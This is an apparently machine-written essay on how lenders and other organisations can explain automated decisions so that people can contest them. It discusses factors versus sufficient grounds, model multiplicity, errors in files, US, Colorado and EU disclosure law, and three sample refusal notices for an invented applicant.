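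The condition is needed because a badly fitting line might slope the wrong way by accident. If the true relationship only rises, the closest it can come to a falling line is to stay flat, and a flat line misses by exactly that variance. A model that follows the falling line more closely than this therefore cannot match the true relationship. Its decisions nearby may still all be right. For example, the artificial model's estimate falls around 0.6 when it should rise, and at 0.55 it is 0.9 instead of 0.55, but the model correctly approves everyone within 0.1 of 0.6.

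Theorem 3 concerns rules about reasons, which make certain facts A sufficient grounds for a decision such as approval. Suppose the system has an anchor B for refusal with a precision of 1 − δ. If more than a share δ of nearby cases meet both A and B, the system decides at least one nearby case wrongly. For example, with a precision of 95%, at most 5% of nearby cases can meet B and still be approved. If 8% meet both A and B, at least 3% are refused even though A is sufficient for approval.

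Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate the first two conflicts with a decision tree fitted to the German credit data. The tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME gave the requested amount a weight of +0.0614, so asking for more appeared to help. They found this case by searching all refused applicants for the smallest change that reversed a decision. They had also let the tree grow until it overfitted, and its accuracy was 68%, slightly worse than the roughly 70% from approving everyone. The example shows that such conflicts occur, but not that they are common in models a competent lender would use.

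The applicant could still use this result to challenge the refusal. If asking for less cannot make a loan riskier, the lender cannot defend both the approval at 1,382 and the refusal at 1,344, so if it stands by the approval, it has to reverse the refusal. But the lender can easily disown an approval it never gave. The argument is stronger when the comparison is with a real customer whose loan the lender still defends.

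A model's error on a file similar to the applicant's may also justify a review. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish evidence that should *trigger* a review, because it shows a serious possibility of error, from evidence that should *overturn* the decision. But Freiesleben and colleagues point out that, for most people, most models get some similar case wrong. A lender that reviewed a decision whenever this happened would therefore review nearly all of its decisions. An auditor who finds such errors should report how many there are and how closely those files resemble the applicant's.

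### When a correct rule covers the person

For rules about reasons, we can conclude more than that there are errors "somewhere". Suppose certain facts really are sufficient grounds for approval, and a lender refuses an applicant of whom those facts are true. The refusal is epistemically contestable because it differs from the decision her features warrant, so the error is in the decision about her.

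At the invented lender, adequate savings and a clean payment record are sufficient grounds for approval, because an applicant with both has a risk of 5% without a new job and 12% with one. Suppose the lender retrains its model, and the new version refuses Ben, who has adequate savings, a clean payment record and a new job, because it puts his risk at 23%. If the rule is correct and his file is accurate, his refusal is wrong, regardless of how the system treats other applicants.

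The third counterexample in the paper does not affect this argument. In it, the correct rule is to refuse everyone below 0.5, and the anchor is that the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. The model wrongly approves people at 0.49 but rightly approves the applicant, who is at 0.55. The correct rule does not cover him, so the example cannot show what follows when a rule does cover the person.

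The wording of Theorem 3 makes this difference easy to miss. The theorem concerns an individual "to whom the reason rule A applies", which most readers will take to mean that she meets the rule's conditions. Elsewhere in the paper, "applies" means that the rule is correct in the context. If the theorem assumes only that the rule is correct nearby, no stronger conclusion follows. If it also assumes that she meets the conditions, the decision about her is wrong regardless of the overlap with the anchor.

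The same gap appears in the paper's real example. A small decision tree refused everyone with a checking-account code of at most 1.5 and a loan of more than 31.5 months, an anchor that covered 83 training cases. The contrary rule was to accept applicants with loans of more than 31 months and a savings code of 3 or more. It covered 29 cases, 10 of which also met the anchor. If the rule is correct, all 10 refusals were unwarranted. Freiesleben and colleagues do not report whether the applicant they were explaining met the savings condition. If she did, the rule settles her case, and if she did not, the 10 cases reveal little about it. (The data record her as a good risk, so her refusal was wrong in fact, but no lender could have known that when it decided.)

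The best reply the authors could give is that rules without exceptions are rare. But a rule with exceptions creates only a presumption, and often a weak one, because the people a good system refuses tend to be the exceptions. Take the rule that adequate savings are enough for a loan. At the invented lender, this is right for 590 (91%) of the 650 applicants with adequate savings, and the average risk among the 650 is only 9.4%. The other 60, whom the lender refuses, have arrears that put their risk at 26%, so the rule gives none of them a case against refusal.

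This reply limits how often the argument works but doesn't refute it. Some exceptionless rules come from the law or from a lender's published policy. Others are less demanding than they sound, because a rule about what features warrant requires only that nobody it covers has a risk above the threshold, not that everyone will repay. To establish such a rule, an auditor has to check the risk in every group it covers, since the average can hide exceptions. Freiesleben and colleagues could also fairly point out that Ben needed only a rule and his own file, not the anchor. That supports their view that explanations alone cannot overturn a decision.

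A correct claim about a factor's direction cannot settle a case in this way. Suppose repayment records prove that a new job raises the risk for people like Ana, although the model lowers her estimate because of it. Her true risk is then higher than that of otherwise identical people with long-held jobs. If the model's 40% is right for them, hers is above 40%. If its 30% is right for her, theirs is below 30%. Neither possibility puts Ana below the limit, because the auditor can learn from a direction only which of two people is riskier, not which side of the limit either is on. Ana would also need a settled case for comparison, such as a riskier applicant who rightly got a loan.

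### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision. One is *predictive multiplicity*, which means that equally good models give different predictions for the same person. Anyone who fits a model makes choices that the data do not determine, such as its settings or the random numbers that start the fitting process. Other choices would have produced models that are just as accurate overall but refuse different people. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) saw this as a "crisis in justifiability" and asked why anyone should have to accept a refusal when an equally accurate model would have approved her.

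Suppose the lender's procedure could have produced 100 equally good models, of which 70 refuse Ana and 30 approve her. If her features warrant approval, 70 of the models are wrong about her, and if they warrant refusal, 30 are. Theorem 4 generalizes this. If the file is accurate, then for a model drawn at random from those the procedure could produce,

P(the model decides wrongly about her) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

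The 30% applies to the lender's procedure before it picked a model, not to the refusal Ana received. If her features warrant refusal, all 70 models that refuse her are right, including the one the lender used. The bound cannot exceed 50%, so disagreement alone cannot show that a decision is more likely wrong than right. It can also be zero when every model is wrong, for instance because they all learned from the same faulty records. Disagreement among models is therefore a factor in favour of reversal, but not a sufficient ground for it.

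Some scholars doubt that disagreement between equally accurate models counts for much against a decision. Black and colleagues report the legal scholar Pauline Kim's view that nobody is entitled to have one equally accurate model chosen over another, and Creel and Hellman's view that arbitrary decisions are a problem only when every lender uses the same algorithm and so refuses the same people. The same argument would also count against many approvals, since many people with loans would have been refused by some other good model. The models may also not be equally good. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes reconciling their disagreements using data not used to fit them.

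How often similarly accurate models disagree depends on the task. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) define a *conflict ratio*, the same minimum of two shares as in Theorem 4. They examined more than 2 million small decision trees of similar accuracy on the COMPAS data about reoffending. For 52% of people, at least one tree disagreed with the others. No organisation could reverse half its decisions on that basis, and Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend human oversight of high-conflict cases instead of automatic reversal. Meding co-wrote both this paper and the one that treats multiplicity as a ground for reversal.

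An auditor can find most of the conflict without millions of models. On the COMPAS data, 500 models disagreed about 48% of people. But the models need to differ in their training data as well as their settings. In a test on artificial data where half the cases were coin tosses by design, 10,000 models trained on the same sample did not reveal much of the conflict, while 200 models trained on random resamples revealed most of it.

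*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found much less disagreement among models built to improve on RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia use to assess the risk of reoffending. The study compared 78 models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. Two models picked at random agreed on 91% of people, and most disagreements concerned people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models assigns. They call this a "built-in appeal" because it automatically grants what a successful objection would have won. Their ordinary scoring models wrongly flagged 43% of those who did not reoffend and missed 17% of those who did. Under the lowest-score policy, the figures were 28% and 31%.

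They defend that trade partly because overestimating a prisoner's risk harms the prisoner, and lenders may reply that refusing a loan is not a punishment. But a lender loses little by giving an applicant the benefit of the doubt when the models disagree because her risk is close to the threshold. If the lender breaks even at a 20% risk, lending at 22% loses on average a tenth of the profit on one repaid loan. If some models estimate her risk at 5% and others at 60%, the lender could lose much more and has better reason to look for further evidence. An auditor should therefore ask for each model's estimate as well as its decision.

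### Wrong information in the file

The second kind of evidence is an error in the person's file. By Theorem 5, the original decision was unwarranted if the model is right, she can prove her true features, and the model decides differently when it runs on them. The theorem assumes that the model is right about everyone, but the proof needs only that it is right about her corrected file. A lender could dispute this weaker assumption only by questioning the model it relies on.

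An error matters only if correcting it changes the decision.

| What is wrong in Ana's file | Risk after correction | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The arrears belong to someone else | 24% | Refuse |
| Her savings are adequate | 16% | Approve |
| Her job is not new | 40% | Refuse |
| The arrears belong to someone else and her job is not new | 10% | Approve |

In the first row, Ana's refusal stands because the other sufficient ground for it, her new job and low savings, still holds. This kind of contest relies on sufficient grounds. Ana's complete corrected record guarantees a decision, and she does not need to know how much each fact counted.

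She does need to see the file and rerun the model. Counterfactual explanations are a poor substitute. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. An explanation that names the ratio she needs would expose the mistake, because she would see that her ratio is already low enough. But she might just as easily receive an explanation about the size of her deposit, which would not expose it. It is simpler for the bank to show her its records and ask whether they are right.

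Ana can argue both that her file is wrong and that equally good models give different results for her, but she should keep the arguments separate because the first assumes the lender's model is reliable, which the second calls into question.

### Evidence the system never considered

A decision can also be wrong because the system ignores something relevant. Freiesleben and colleagues call a new fact *overruling evidence* if adding it to the recorded features changes which decision is warranted. For example, a student accused of cheating might produce early drafts and handwritten notes. Ana might show that she owns a flat outright, which the lender never asks about. If the default rate is only 15% among people who have her record and own a flat outright, then her three recorded features and the flat together warrant approval, even though the three features alone warrant refusal.

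Overruling evidence works as a factor, by outweighing the facts already on file or by undercutting them. In Huang and Grote's example of undercutting, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets are often low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia and has too much iron. The usual link between diet and fatigue does not hold for him, so the prediction loses its support. Such evidence also limits what a sufficient ground can establish. "Low savings and arrears guarantee refusal" is true of the lender's system, but it justifies refusing Ana only if nothing outside the file could matter.

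Freiesleben and colleagues use Theorem 6 to show why new evidence should prevail. They claim that ideal models that use more features never make more decisions that are wrong in fact. This is true if the threshold is 50%, as in their artificial examples, but not in general. Suppose the invented lender recorded only whether applicants had new jobs. The risk of default is 19% for applicants with new jobs and 11% for the rest, so the lender would approve everyone and be wrong about the 137 in every 1,000 who default. If it also recorded savings and arrears, it would be wrong about 244, because it would refuse 183 people who would have repaid.

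The extra evidence is still worth having, because the lender does not count all mistakes equally. One default costs it as much as four repaid loans earn, and at that ratio the two additional features raise its profit from the equivalent of 313 repaid loans to 437. It is still true that free evidence, properly used, never makes decisions worse on average *by the decision maker's own measure of costs*, but an applicant cannot infer from this that more evidence will mean fewer wrongful refusals.

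In practice, the lender has no model of how flats affect the risk, so Ana has to argue that her flat lowers it enough. Applicants will also volunteer only the facts that help them. A lender should therefore give most weight to new evidence that it can verify, and be most willing to consider it when its model predicts poorly or gives an uncertain prediction for the applicant.

### Judging lenders by their own standards

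This approach holds the lender to standards it has chosen. "Normatively correct" means only that a decision fits the principle the lender follows, not that the principle is morally right. This helps in negotiation, because a lender that wants to lend to people who will repay has its own reason to correct a mistake about Ana. But it doesn't help someone who objects to the standard itself. The 183 good borrowers whom the invented lender refuses might reasonably say that its threshold is too strict, but the lender would still be following its own rule. The same is true of a school that accepts many false accusations to catch more cheats.

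The most serious omission is discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge leaving aside. If ethnicity helps predict default, the features may warrant a loan refusal that depends on it. Huang and Grote treat discrimination as a central ground for contesting a decision. They think an applicant who would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, can demand that the employer revoke its decision, even if race was not the main reason and some smaller change would also have got him the interview.

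Here a single finding about a factor can show a breach, which a claim about direction could not. A ban on using race applies to how the employer decides, so evidence that race made the difference is enough, whatever the applicant's merits. Other cases need more evidence. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skill jobs after taking personality tests. A finding that better test results would have got him an interview helps him only if he can also show that his condition lowered his scores and had little bearing on the work.

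For the same reason, an explanation written for recourse is seldom useful for contesting a decision. Recourse advice covers things the applicant can change, such as her savings, while a claim of discrimination usually concerns things she cannot change, such as her race or age. Such advice may even mislead her by implying that she is responsible for correcting a wrongful refusal. The relevant comparison can also be hard to find. A system might reject a Black woman who would also have been rejected as a white woman or a Black man, but accepted as a white man. With ten protected characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to consider, before counting the different values each could take.

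Since the employer has little incentive to disclose the damaging comparison, Huang and Grote propose letting applicants choose a limited number of comparisons to run themselves, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The limit protects other people's data and makes the model harder to copy, but an applicant may run out of attempts before finding the comparison that would prove her case.

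## Writing the explanation for the person affected

Most refused applicants will never run their own comparison. They get a letter, and its contents depend largely on what the law requires the lender to write. Laws that require reasons usually require factors. A few also require sufficient grounds, but use the word "factor" for those too.

### The duty to give reasons in US credit law

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, sets out the details. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the regulation's rule that a lender may not simply say that its decision followed internal standards or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. "Your estimated risk was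 above our limit" would therefore not be enough.

The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, mostly treats reasons as factors. A lender must give reasons that accurately describe what it "actually considered or scored", and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even one with no obvious connection to repaying a loan, such as the age of the applicant's car. A lender can therefore meet the duty by truthfully citing a feature that influenced the decision, even if that feature is poor evidence of default or one that a fair lender would ignore.

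The commentary sets no number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. It also lets the lender leave out how or why a factor counted, so a letter may cite "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". This does little harm when everyone can guess which way the factor counted. But if Ana's letter cited "length of employment", she would assume that her new job had counted against her, when it had lowered her estimate. The lender would have been wrong to list it, and she could not see the mistake without being told which way it counted.

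One passage requires a sufficient ground. Some lenders automatically refuse applicants who are minors, have declared bankruptcy or have a bad history with that lender, and they must then disclose the specific "automatic-denial factor". It is less clear whether this covers Ana. Low savings and arrears together guarantee a refusal at the invented lender, but this follows from the risk estimates and the 20% limit, not from a rule that anyone wrote. The commentary refers to decision methods with features that "call for automatic denial", which most naturally means rules that someone deliberately included. If so, two lenders could refuse exactly the same people, and only the one that wrote down its rule would have to disclose it.

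When a program and an employee both take part in a decision, the reasons must come from the stage at which the applicant failed. If Ana had passed the automated stage and an employee had then refused her, the letter would have to give the factors the employee reviewed, even if the program had also scored them. If her score had fallen in a grey band and the employee had made the final decision, the letter would have to give reasons from both stages.

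The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a second list, which is easy to confuse with the reasons for the decision. A lender that uses a credit score must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. Those factors explain the score, which may be only one input to the lender's own model, and the CFPB does not accept them as a substitute for the lender's reasons. An auditor who finds both lists in one letter should check the key factors against the credit scoring model and the reasons against the lender's own model.

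### Two permitted ways to choose the main reasons

The commentary gives two acceptable methods for choosing reasons from a scoring system. Both report the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for that factor. One method uses the average for everyone who applied, and the other uses the average for applicants who only just passed. A lender may also use any method that produces results substantially similar to either's.

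This works as intended on an additive scorecard. On the scorecard that best fits the invented lender's risks, Ana is about 12 points worse than the average applicant on arrears, 6 on savings and 2 on her job. The applicants who only just pass have low savings and a new job, so compared with them she is 16 points worse on arrears and no worse on anything else. Arrears are the main reason in both comparisons, but the letter would mention her savings only if she were compared with the average applicant.

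The lender's actual model doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so the lender needs a substitute such as Shapley values. The main reason then depends on which applicants Ana is compared with. Compared with all applicants, her arrears are the largest factor and her savings the second largest. The approved applicants nearest the actual limit have arrears and a new job, so compared with them, her low savings are the only reason. "We refused you because of low savings" is a complete answer in that case, but when she is compared with all applicants it omits the largest factor, which the commentary forbids.

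The commentary does not require the lender to tell Ana which comparison it used. An examiner should ask which one it was and when the lender adopted it, because a lender free to switch methods between applicants could keep an awkward factor out of almost any letter.

### Withdrawn guidance and a warning about proxies

Lenders once had more detailed federal guidance on this. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they had to give specific reasons even if they used complex, opaque algorithms. On 12 May 2025 it withdrew the circular, one of nearly 70 guidance documents it revoked that month, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. In another circular, the CFPB (2023) had warned lenders not to tick a reason on its sample form if that reason did not accurately describe the decision.

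Withdrawing a circular does not change the regulation it interpreted. The commentary still requires the actual reasons, and it makes no exception for models that are hard to explain. The bigger change is that the bureau is now less likely to act on a bad letter, because it has dismissed most of its enforcement actions, as Morgan Lewis also record.

PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (November 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve had warned banks about rent and employment records, which can act as *proxies*, permitted facts that carry information about characteristics lenders may not use. If people from one ethnic group change jobs more often because employers treat them worse, a model that penalizes new jobs will also penalize the group. A letter giving "length of employment" as the reason for denial would accurately state what influenced the system,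 but the applicant could not detect the problem from it. An auditor would have to compare outcomes across groups and ask whether the feature predicts default well enough to justify its effect.

PYMNTS also points out that a borrower's rights depend on where the lender got a record. When a consumer report contributes to a refusal, the lender must identify the company that supplied it. This could matter more to Ana than the ranking of her factors. If the arrears in her file belong to someone else with the same name, she needs to know which company's records to correct.

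### Colorado's law from January 2027

Colorado will soon require explanations for decisions well beyond lending. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarizes the act, which replaces the state's 2024 AI law, which never took effect. The new act covers decisions about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential public services. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the organisation must describe in plain language the part its system played. The person can ask to correct factual errors in her data and ask for a human to review and reconsider the decision. She cannot sue under the act, so enforcement is up to the state's attorney general.

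The act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. In May 2026, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the act, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on 20 November.

An organisation has these duties only if its system "materially influences" the decision. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the system's output must both be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome. Ana's arrears would pass the first test, because they raised her estimate by 6 points, but fail the second, because the lender would have refused her without them. Colorado applies both tests to the output as a whole. The tests are difficult to apply when an employee sees the output and then decides.

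Under an interim draft of the state's rules, dated 6 October 2026, officials would presume that the program's output influenced the decision whenever the employee had reviewed the output and the decision agreed with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this confuses correlation with causation. An employee may review the file independently and reach the same conclusion as the program. He is right that agreement alone cannot show influence. But the organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, and it holds the records of what the employee looked at, which the applicant has no way of finding out. Placing the burden of proof on the organisation seems fair as long as officials accept good evidence.

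The 11 August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) requires the organisation's letter to give the principal reasons accurately and specifically, and to identify any automatic-denial factor. These main requirements resemble the federal ones. In one model letter, an applicant for help with closing costs is refused because her income is above the programme's limit of $75,000. That is a sufficient ground, and a good one to give, because she can compare the limit with her own payslips and with anyone else's.

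The August draft went further than federal law in two ways that would help an auditor. First, if a decision relied on a score, the organisation would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. In one example, a landlord charges a larger deposit because of a risk score of 82 out of 100, based on the tenant's rental history and credit score. Second, an organisation that could not accurately explain the principal reasons for a decision would be breaking the law. The CFPB made a similar point in its withdrawn circular, but Colorado's version would be binding. The state has since revised the draft, so lenders should work from the final text.

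Under the August draft, a lender that already sends the federal notice would not have to explain the refusal again. It would add the person's rights and a way to find out which system the lender used, who developed it, what types of data it used, and where the data came from.

Under the draft, "credit score and length of employment" is specific enough. *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill's comment for Contestability on the October version, explains why a category like that doesn't help people challenge a decision. An applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information" doesn't know what to investigate. If she learns that it recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can dispute the four months, the way the employer applied its requirement, or what it inferred from the shortfall. Thornhill also wants organisations to separate the factors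 behind a system's output from their own reasons for acting on it. For the invented lender, low savings and arrears are factors behind the output. Its reason for refusing at 30% is that it loses money, on average, above 20%.

The October draft would let people request their final score. Crenshaw wants less disclosure because, he argues, others could use the scores to work out a company's model. This could happen to the invented lender, since eight applicants with different files could pool their letters and reconstruct its entire table. A model with 20 yes/no features has more than a million possible files, but someone could approximate it from far fewer. But without the estimates, nobody outside the lender can check that low savings added 14 points. Giving each person her own score and an examiner the rest would protect most of the model.

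He also asks the state to exempt tools that only apply fixed cut-offs set by people. These tools are easy to understand, but exempting them would remove the duty for the decisions where a sufficient ground is easy to state and most useful to receive.

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. They cover fewer systems because they apply only where no human is properly involved. But they let a person ask how the system processed her information, including its parameters and its output in her case. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, businesses must also let her either opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, with some exceptions.

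### What European courts and lawmakers ask for

European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

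The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be sufficient, because she could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it includes what the facts are being compared with, which a list of principal reasons does not. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

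Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness. "Main elements" could mean factors or grounds, and the article doesn't specify which. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Under the Act as adopted, the article applies from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, so a lender should confirm the date in the current text.

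### What a short list of features takes for granted

American principal reasons and the counterfactual explanations favoured by the European court share a weakness. Both highlight a few features and withhold the rest, as Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). They argue that such explanations are useful only if several unstated assumptions hold. Most of those assumptions fail for the invented lender.

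One assumption is that a person can change one feature without changing others. Ana needs time to build up her savings, and in that time her job stops being new. Another is that the data alone can show which of two changes is smaller. A program may treat an extra £1,000 in savings as equal to another six months in a job because the two differences are equally common among applicants. But if Ana has children to support and a secure post, she may find it harder to save the £1,000 than to stay in her job for six more months.

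The features may also matter elsewhere in her life. Following advice to stay in a job could improve her credit but make her miss out on a better salary. The explanations also assume that the model stays the same, that increasing a given feature always pushes the decision in the same direction, and that there are only two outcomes. The invented lender's treatment of new jobs breaks the second assumption. Retraining the model would break the first, and offering half-size loans would break the third.

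The three authors point out that a lender that wants to respect Ana's choices has to either guess which features she could change or ask her for more private information so that it can choose for her. Either way, the lender decides which changes she hears about. It could reduce this problem by giving her several possible changes and letting her pick, but each extra one reveals more of the model.

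### Are people owed an explanation at all?

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) bases the right on people's interest in speaking up for themselves, which she calls informed self-advocacy. People subject to an institution's decisions need to understand its rules well enough to plan around them. After a decision, they need to know why it was made so that they can point out mistakes and hold the institution to account. These two needs call for different statements, since Ana would plan best with rules that hold across many files, but to object she needs to know what drove the decision about her, including any fact that is wrong.

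In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor thinks the explanations that such moral arguments require are difficult and perhaps impossible to extract from an opaque system. She would rather judge these systems by their outcomes. Her doubt applies most strongly to justifying reasons. Rerunning the model cannot show Ana why a lender *should* care about her savings, so a person at the lender has to explain that. Her doubt applies less to claims about influence, which anyone with access can check by rerunning the model, however opaque it is.

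Judging outcomes can also miss errors in individual files. An auditor could find the lender's estimates accurate and its refusals fair across groups even if Ana's file contained someone else's arrears. Nobody is better placed than Ana to notice that mistake, but she can do so only if somebody tells her what the file says. Baum and colleagues make a similar case for giving reasons to staff, such as the personnel manager who disagreed with his hiring system.

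The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk objects that explanations given to individuals leave them dependent. Ana, for example, cannot rerun the model or see anyone else's file, so she has to trust the lender's account or find an expert who can test it. A better-written letter won't change that by itself. It helps if a regulator or consumer group collects the letters, and if each letter makes a claim that outsiders can refute with ordinary evidence, such as a claim that some fact was a sufficient ground for the decision.

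Experiments on explanations have mostly measured how people feel about them or how well they help people predict a system's output. Henning and Langenbach's participants found decisions fairer when they came with reasons, but a plausible false reason might have pleased them as much. Prediction is closer to what Ana needs. To test their anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict a model's output on new cases or say they didn't know. Students who saw anchors attempted fewer predictions than those who saw LIME's weights, but they were generally more accurate and faster.

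This is to be expected of rules. An anchor includes the conditions under which it holds, so a reader can tell when it doesn't apply. A list of weights appears to apply everywhere, which can lead people to use it where it is wrong. But it is easier to explain a decision to students with technical training than to people who have just been refused a loan, and predicting the model's next output is a different task from finding a mistake in one's own file.

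### Three notices for Ana

The lender could tell Ana the truth in three ways. Here is a notice that gives factors:

> Our system estimated your risk of default at 30%, and our limit is 20%. Compared with someone whose file is otherwise the same, your low savings raised the estimate by 14 points and your past arrears raised it by 6. Your new job lowered it by 10.

This gives more than US law requires, since it includes directions, sizes and a comparison case. An examiner can check it with three reruns. Ana can see that her savings mattered most and that her new job helped, so she has no reason to regret changing jobs. She can also work out that removing the arrears would leave her at 24%, still over the limit.

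However, she cannot safely combine the figures. Suppose the arrears belong to someone else and the lender also has her starting date wrong, so her job is not new. If she subtracts 6 points and adds 10, she gets 34% and might decide that complaining is pointless. But with both facts corrected, the lender's estimate would be 10%, and it would approve her. The notice needs one more sentence: "You cannot add these effects together, so if more than one of these facts is wrong, ask us for a new estimate."

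A notice that gives sufficient grounds would read differently:

> We refuse every applicant who has low savings and past arrears. We also refuse every applicant who has low savings and a new job. Our records show all three of these facts about you, so either rule would have been enough to refuse you.

People without access to the model, such as a consumer group, can test this notice by looking for an approved customer with low savings and arrears. Ana's neighbour got a loan with low savings, but that no longer makes the letter look dishonest, because neither rule covers him if he has no arrears and has been in his job for years. Ana can also see from the notice that a successful complaint about her records must show that neither rule fits her, so disproving the arrears alone will not help.

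But she would probably conclude that her new job had counted against her. She also doesn't learn how close she came to getting the loan, and she might assume that she will get one if neither of these two rules applies to her. The lender also refuses everyone who has arrears and no new job. These three rules account for every refusal, so this lender could print its whole policy in three sentences. A lender that uses hundreds of features could not do this, and would have to warn readers that other rules exist.

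The last version gives the change that would have been enough:

> If your savings had been adequate, with the same job and payment record, we would have estimated your risk at 16% and approved the loan. Under our present system, this applies only while your job still counts as new. After that, we will refuse you for as long as your arrears are on file, whatever your savings. Once the arrears are no longer on file, we will approve you even if your savings are low.

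This is the only notice from which Ana can work out what to do and when. If she can save quickly, she should apply while her job is new. Otherwise she should wait until the arrears come off her file, when she will not need the savings. She can also use the notice to dispute the refusal if she can prove that her savings were adequate when she applied, because the lender has stated in it that adequate savings would have led to approval.

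The notice commits the lender on future decisions, so it should state how long the commitment lasts and what happens if the model changes. It also omits that the arrears raised her estimate, so an examiner who saw only this version could not tell whether the arrears had any influence while her job was new.

The table shows how each notice, as quoted above, would guide Ana if she found a mistake in her file.

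| What Ana can prove | Factors | Sufficient grounds | Change that would have been enough | What the lender's system would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arrears are not hers | Refusal stands, at 24% | Refusal stands | No guidance | Refuse |
| Her job is not new | Refusal stands, at 40% | Refusal stands | Refusal stands | Refuse |
| Both of these | Refusal seems to stand, at 34% | Neither rule fits her | Approval | Approve |
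| Her savings are adequate | Approval, at 16% | Neither rule fits her | Approval | Approve |

A lender with room for only one version should send the third, with its estimate and limit, because few applicants will audit the model and most will want to know whether to complain or wait. In the US, the lender would still have to list the principal reasons, which takes one more sentence. The sufficient grounds are more useful to regulators and consumer groups, and the lender could publish them for everyone instead of putting them in each letter.

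All three versions use terms that Ana cannot check as they stand. "Low savings" and "new job" are the lender's labels for an amount and a date. The letter should give the amount and date on file next to the cut-offs, as in Thornhill's example of four months against a cut-off of twelve. It should also name whoever supplied the record of arrears.
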